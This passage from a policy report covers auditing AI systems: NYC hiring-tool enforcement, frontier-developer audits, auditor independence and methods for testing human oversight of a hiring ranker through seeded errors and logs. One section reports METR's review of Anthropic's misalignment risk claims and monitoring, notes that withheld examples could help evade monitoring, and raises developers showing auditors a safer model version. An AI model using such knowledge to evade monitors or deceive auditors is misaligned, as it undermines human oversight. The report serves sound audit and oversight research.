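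The ratio can also be misleading. Suppose the two groups in the earlier fairness example were women and men instead of mothers and other applicants. The version that advanced 20 per cent of each group would have a perfect ratio of 1, even though it wrongly rejected a third of the deserving women and only a ninth of the deserving men. The version with equal error rates would advance 25 per cent of the women and about 19 per cent of the men, giving a ratio of 0.75. An employer that wanted good published figures would therefore choose the first version, which wrongly rejects more deserving women.

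In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The supermarket chain could argue that it needs no audit because its recruiter makes the decision.

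Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also found that 75 per cent of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

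Relying on complaints works badly here because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a tool was used, let alone whether anyone audited it. The EU will have the same problem with hiring systems if its authorities mainly wait for complaints.

### Audits of frontier developers

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Laws in California and New York already make such developers publish safety frameworks, and an auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But if the company's own framework is the only standard, the auditor cannot fault a threshold for being too lenient. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months,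 so an annual audit might examine several models that customers no longer use.

METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report illustrates what a closer examination can achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities provide less assurance as models become more capable.

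METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a greater risk.

After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably. Companies may have good reasons to withhold such examples from the public, since they could help someone evade the monitoring, but can still show them to a trusted reviewer.

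Stephen Casper and colleagues made a broader case for access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers, while one with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings or retrain it to see whether dangerous abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the company's own test results. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on secured computers to reduce the risk that someone steals the model.

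### Levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to interpret if it states how thoroughly the auditor looked. Financial auditors already distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means they have gathered enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. Limited assurance means they state only that they found no sign of a serious error.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of auditing for AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and it might be strict enough to support an international agreement. The paper recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

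Such levels would help customers compare audits, which now vary greatly in depth even when they have the same name. The levels could also give a false sense of precision, because even an auditor with full access to a company's records needs a test that can detect the danger. METR doubted whether Anthropic's methods could do that for misalignment.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

A certifier that refuses too many certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Even an honest auditor may give a good customer the benefit of the doubt.

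Lawmakers have tried several remedies in finance. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. At listed companies, independent directors have to choose the auditor, and the audit firm may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. The lead auditor has to change every five years, and a public board inspects the audit firms. The EU usually also requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow longer. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but do not guarantee a good audit. The accounting firm EY had audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade when, in 2020, €1.9 billion turned out to be missing.

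A company that expects an inspection can hide violations. The French manufacturer PIP made breast implants with industrial silicone and hid the silicone when inspectors from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, came to check the quality system. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years. An AI developer could similarly give auditors a more careful version of its model than the one it sells. Auditors could guard against this by also testing the model through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer which one.

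The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

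These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the measures together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The method also works only if someone can repeat the measurement and tell which figure is right. Experienced recruiters could do this for the ranking system's error rates by rereading the same applications, but it would be much harder to do for the risk that a frontier model is misaligned.

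The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act adopts part of this approach for a small group of systems. Where the AI Office is in charge and the law requires an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer hires it. Providers of most other biometric systems that need a notified body can choose which one to use.

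## How human oversight is audited

An auditor has to decide what it means for human oversight to be effective. In the management-system definition, which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) shares with ISO/IEC 42001, "effective" means only that an organisation did what it planned and achieved the results it planned. Researchers and regulators who study oversight usually mean that it reduces harm. The EDPS, for example, calls oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

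An audit can confirm that an organisation carried out its oversight plan but miss that the oversight failed to correct errors. The recruiter opened all 800 rejected applications but corrected only two of the 40 wrongful rejections. The supermarket chain may still have done everything it planned, if the plan was to train her, let her change any mark and have her open every file.

The two meanings would be the same if the chain had planned for the recruiter to correct, say, at least 80 per cent of wrongful rejections. An auditor should therefore read the plan first. If it lists only activities, the auditor can confirm that all of them were completed and still learn little about what happened to the applicants.

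Auditors can draw on documents, inspection of the interface, records of use and experiments with overseers. Each source provides stronger evidence than the one before it, but is also more expensive.

### Documents and checklists

Documents can establish who oversees a system, what that person is allowed to do and what training they have had. They are easy to check, and a gap in them can be enough to show that oversight is inadequate without an experiment, for example when nobody at the organization can name the overseer.

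Complete documents are weak evidence that human oversight works. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on hiring tools from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes an employer whose tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated those rejections as solely automated decisions. Most of the employers it dealt with thought their tools merely supported human decisions, and an auditor who read only the training records would probably have agreed.

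*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum contrasts checklists with empirical tests. The paper's sample checklist includes whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor can check such items quickly, but no list is ever complete because someone could always add another detail, such as how long an overseer may work without a break. Without concrete standards, a company can also justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

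In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice and correct bad outputs. The test requires people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but a checklist can give clear results even when oversight is very poor. A recruiter with 20 seconds per file, for instance, could pass every item on the sample checklist. It would be safer to run experiments on the systems that could do the most harm, and on a few others chosen at random.

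Most of the methods auditors have today are checklists. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human oversight, none of which tests behaviour, while five of their seven checks for technical robustness do, including stress tests and simulated attacks. Three of the oversight checks cover whether users can consent to the AI, adjust it to their preferences or switch it off, which has little to do with catching errors. The lists are not meant to be exhaustive, and an auditor could easily turn one of the other oversight checks, on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, into an experiment.

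### Trying the controls

To inspect the interface, an auditor can sit at the recruiter's screen with some test applications, change a "reject" to "advance" and follow the change to the outgoing letter. The auditor should test the stop button in the same way.

The auditor can also count the clicks each decision takes. If confirming a rejection takes one click, while changing it takes six and a written explanation, the design favours confirmation. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine whether the system gives clear feedback, whether frequent alerts could tire the overseer, and whether overseers should form their own view before they see the system's output.

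This kind of inspection shows what the recruiter could do. But the auditor knows which test application to change, while the recruiter has to find the wrong marks herself.

### What the logs contain

Records of use show what overseers did in their ordinary work. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went to public enquiry in May 2026 and is mainly for providers. It covers how to identify the events a system should log, and groups them by purpose:

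- analysing hazardous situations
- detecting changes that may amount to a substantial modification
- monitoring the product after sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

Other clauses cover privacy and how the logs are stored and protected. The draft has a separate clause on the people involved in reviewing outputs, but only for remote biometric identification. For a hiring system, any requirement to log the recruiter's work would have to come from the more general clauses or from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that the draft cites for some of its requirements. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes the standard as a common set of logging capabilities with a supporting information model. According to VDE, routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions trigger logging.

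The system records an event when the recruiter changes a mark, but it may record nothing when she leaves a mark alone. A log of interventions alone would then look the same whether she had read the application and agreed with the mark or had never opened the file. For each application, an auditor needs the system's mark, the final decision, and the times when the recruiter opened and closed the file. Such detailed records also put the recruiter under surveillance, so the chain should restrict who can see them and for what purpose.

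### Why an override rate proves little

*Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. Such a log can be reduced to an override rate, the share of outputs that people change, but the same rate can arise in very different ways. Suppose the recruiter changes ten of 1,000 marks, an override rate of 1 per cent (all numbers are invented).

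| Wrong marks by the system | Marks the recruiter changes | Wrong marks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | All 10 wrong marks | 0 |
| 100 | 10 of the wrong marks | 90 |
| 10 | 10 correct marks | 20 |

A system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time with a perfect overseer has the same override rate as one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time with an overseer who catches a tenth of the errors. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know which outputs were wrong.

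An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether the officers exercise independent judgement. Those questions are reasonable, but as with the recruiter's marks, the figure means little without the system's error rate.

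A sudden change in the override rate helps the auditor decide where to look. If a recruiter's override rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent after a model update, either the model has improved or the recruiter has stopped checking it. The auditor can also use logs to prove that oversight failed. If they show that the recruiter confirmed 300 rejections without opening the files, she cannot have reviewed those applications.

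### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, the tester places known errors among real outputs and measures how many the overseer catches. For the ranking system, the tester could mark "reject" on old applications from people who several experienced recruiters all agree deserved to advance.

Suppose the recruiter catches 45 of 50 seeded errors, or 90 per cent. Her result might differ with another 50 files. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 78 to 97 per cent, so the chain could report a rate of 90 per cent even though she may be missing more than one error in five.

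An auditor who wants to show that she catches at least 90 per cent needs a test that someone below that level would rarely pass. If she catches each error with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, her chance of catching all *n* seeded errors is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors has a just under 5 per cent chance of catching all of 29 errors. Catching all 29 therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that she catches at least 90 per cent. To show that she catches at least 99 per cent, she would have to catch all of 299 errors, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

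A test that allows no misses will fail many good overseers. Someone who catches 95 per cent of errors would find all 29 errors only about 23 per cent of the time. A larger test can allow some misses and still show that the overseer's true detection rate is at least 90 per cent.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 29 | 0 |
| 46 | 1 |
| 61 | 2 |

The auditor must choose the test size and the number of permitted misses beforehand, or a company could keep adding files until the result looked good. The ICO similarly expects a written test plan to include the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.

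Larger tests also take more time. In the invented month, one rejection in 20 is wrong. To keep that proportion, the tester has to include 19 correct rejections for each seeded error. At three minutes per file, the recruiter spends an hour on each seeded error and the 19 files that go with it. A test with 29 errors therefore takes 29 hours, and one with 299 takes more than seven working weeks.

The correct rejections are useful because they reveal false alarms. The test also needs varied errors. If all 29 applicants were licensed forklift drivers whom the system had rejected for lacking a licence, a perfect score would not show that the recruiter can judge a career gap.

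### False threats at the airport

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether they spotted it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that EU rules at many airports require officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. The average detection rate at the airport in the study was 88 per cent.

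The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the set of false images that the UK government approves for its airports. A public authority could approve seeded errors for hiring systems in the same way, so that companies would not choose their own tests. For judging individual officers, the 2005 paper *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results until the sample is large enough and using a large library of images that represent the items officers have to find.

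The composite images have not always been realistic, even with this long experience. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 officers rated 600 of them and found a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34 per cent. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in trays but 8 per cent for closed bags. If officers learn to recognise fakes, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons. A recruiter might likewise recognise seeded applications by a repeated phrase or an address that does not exist.

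The proportion of errors in a test also affects the result. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when 50 per cent do. A quick test in which half the marks are wrong would therefore probably overstate the share of errors the recruiter would catch if errors were rarer.

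Testing can also change the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a known T and gave feedback on them, while false alarms remained rare. When students searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays.

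Spotting letters is very different from judging job applications. But if the effect carries over, a chain that seeds only career gaps may teach its recruiter to look for career gaps and overlook good applicants with foreign diplomas. Her measured detection rate might also not hold once the chain stops seeding errors.

### Secrecy and harm to applicants

If a recruiter knows when she will be tested, she will read more carefully then. The chain can tell her that it plants errors throughout the year without saying when, just as airport officers know that false images will appear but not in which bag. The ICO suggests another covert test, which gives deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI. This could show whether a recruiter abandons a correct judgement when challenged.

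Errors planted to test an overseer must not harm anyone if the overseer misses them. AESIA (2025) would confine its deliberate-error mode to test environments, because the mode could cause a real error in live use. This is clearly right for an insulin pump, where a doctor who overlooked a false dose might harm a patient.

In hiring, the chain may be able to test safely during ordinary work by adding fictitious applications without changing any real applicant's mark. The system would have to remove the fictitious applicants before anyone sent letters or booked interviews, and they must not take any of the 200 places on the "advance" list. This departs from AESIA's advice, so an auditor should check the removal step before the first test. If that step is unreliable, the chain should test only on old files.

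### The draft clause on automation bias

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause titled "Testing for automation bias". According to DIN's table of contents, the clause takes up less than a page, which is too short to set out a full experimental method. The title doesn't show whether the test is required or recommended, or what result a system would need to pass.

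A recruiter can miss a seeded error because the application is hard to judge, so a seeded-error test alone does not measure automation bias. To isolate the bias, a tester could give the same deserving applications to two similar groups of recruiters, one of which would see a wrong "reject" mark on each application while the other saw no mark. If the group without the marks recognised 80 per cent of the deserving applicants and the group with them recognised 55 per cent (invented figures), the marks would account for the 25-percentage-point difference.

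Knowing the cause helps the company choose a remedy. If the mark misleads recruiters, the software company could hide it until they have recorded their own view. If recruiters do badly even without the mark, they need more time or better information about the applicants. For work that is not urgent, the EDPS mentions a simpler version of the test in which overseers record their decision before they see the system's. The auditor can then count how often overseers abandon a correct decision after seeing a wrong one from the system.

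### Who should run the tests

The provider designs the oversight and the deployer staffs it, so a test by either company alone would be incomplete. AESIA wants the provider to build the deliberate-error mode, and the deployer to use it before the system goes live and when training staff.

The provider should also run tests before the first sale. If well-trained recruiters with three minutes per file miss half the errors, the fault probably lies in the product, and customers cannot correct it by hiring more carefully. The draft quality management standard from CEN-CENELEC states only that verification of measures against risks to fundamental rights "can include" testing under real-world conditions, and it lists expert review and consultation as other possibilities.

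A good result at the software company does not show how a tired recruiter at the chain performs in December. The Parliament Magazine opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for testing each high-risk application. This would be difficult for small deployers, because a shop with 50 applicants a month could not gather enough seeded errors for a reliable conclusion. The software company could combine results from many small customers, but a good average might hide a shop where nobody reads the files.

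Both companies benefit from a high score, so an independent auditor should choose the seeded errors and withhold the answers until the test is over.

### An audit plan for the ranking system

Suppose the software company assumes in its risk file that recruiters correct at least 80 per cent of wrongful rejections before the letters go out. An audit plan for the supermarket chain might include the following checks (all the limits are invented).

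| What the auditor checks | How often | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents on the recruiter's authority and workload | Every year and when the recruiter changes | She needs permission to change a mark, or has less than three minutes per file |
| The override and stop functions | Before first use and after each software update | Any wrong letter goes out in 20 trial changes and one trial stop |
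| Logs of opened files | Every month | She confirmed more than 5 per cent of rejections without opening the file |
| The software company's test for automation bias | Before the first sale and after each redesign of the screen | A wrong mark lowers recognition of deserving applicants by more than 10 percentage points |
| Seeded errors, 25 per quarter | Every quarter and every year | She catches 16 or fewer in a quarter, or fewer than 87 of 100 in a year |
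| A second reading of 100 random rejections that she left unchanged | Every month, before the letters go out | The readers find more than 20 wrongful rejections in a year |
| A second reading of all the marks she changed | Every month | She advanced more than 40 unsuitable applicants |

Catching 16 or fewer of 25 seeded errors is strong evidence that a recruiter is below the target, because one who catches 80 per cent would score that low less than 5 per cent of the time. The yearly limit of 87 out of 100 instead requires the chain to show that the target is met. A recruiter who catches exactly 80 per cent would reach 87 less than 5 per cent of the time, while one who catches 90 per cent would reach it about seven times in eight.

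Half of the seeded applications should come from fictitious mothers with career gaps. The auditor should also record a failure if the recruiter catches fewer than 40 of the 50 errors in these applications. A recruiter who caught only 39 of them but 48 of the 50 other errors would still reach a total of 87, which could hide a serious weakness.

The second reading of unchanged rejections is a safeguard in case the seeded errors are too easy to spot. If the recruiter corrects 80 per cent of the real errors, eight wrongful rejections remain each month, and the second readers should find about 13 of these in the 1,200 files they check each year. If she corrects only half, they should find about 31. Two readers who cannot see the marks would together need ten hours a month, a quarter of the time the recruiter spends on her review.

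After a failed quarter, the chain should hold the rejection letters until a second person has reread the whole batch. After a failed year, the software company should replace the 80 per cent figure in its risk file with the measured rate and recalculate the residual risk. If the result exceeds the company's own limit, it should stop selling the system.
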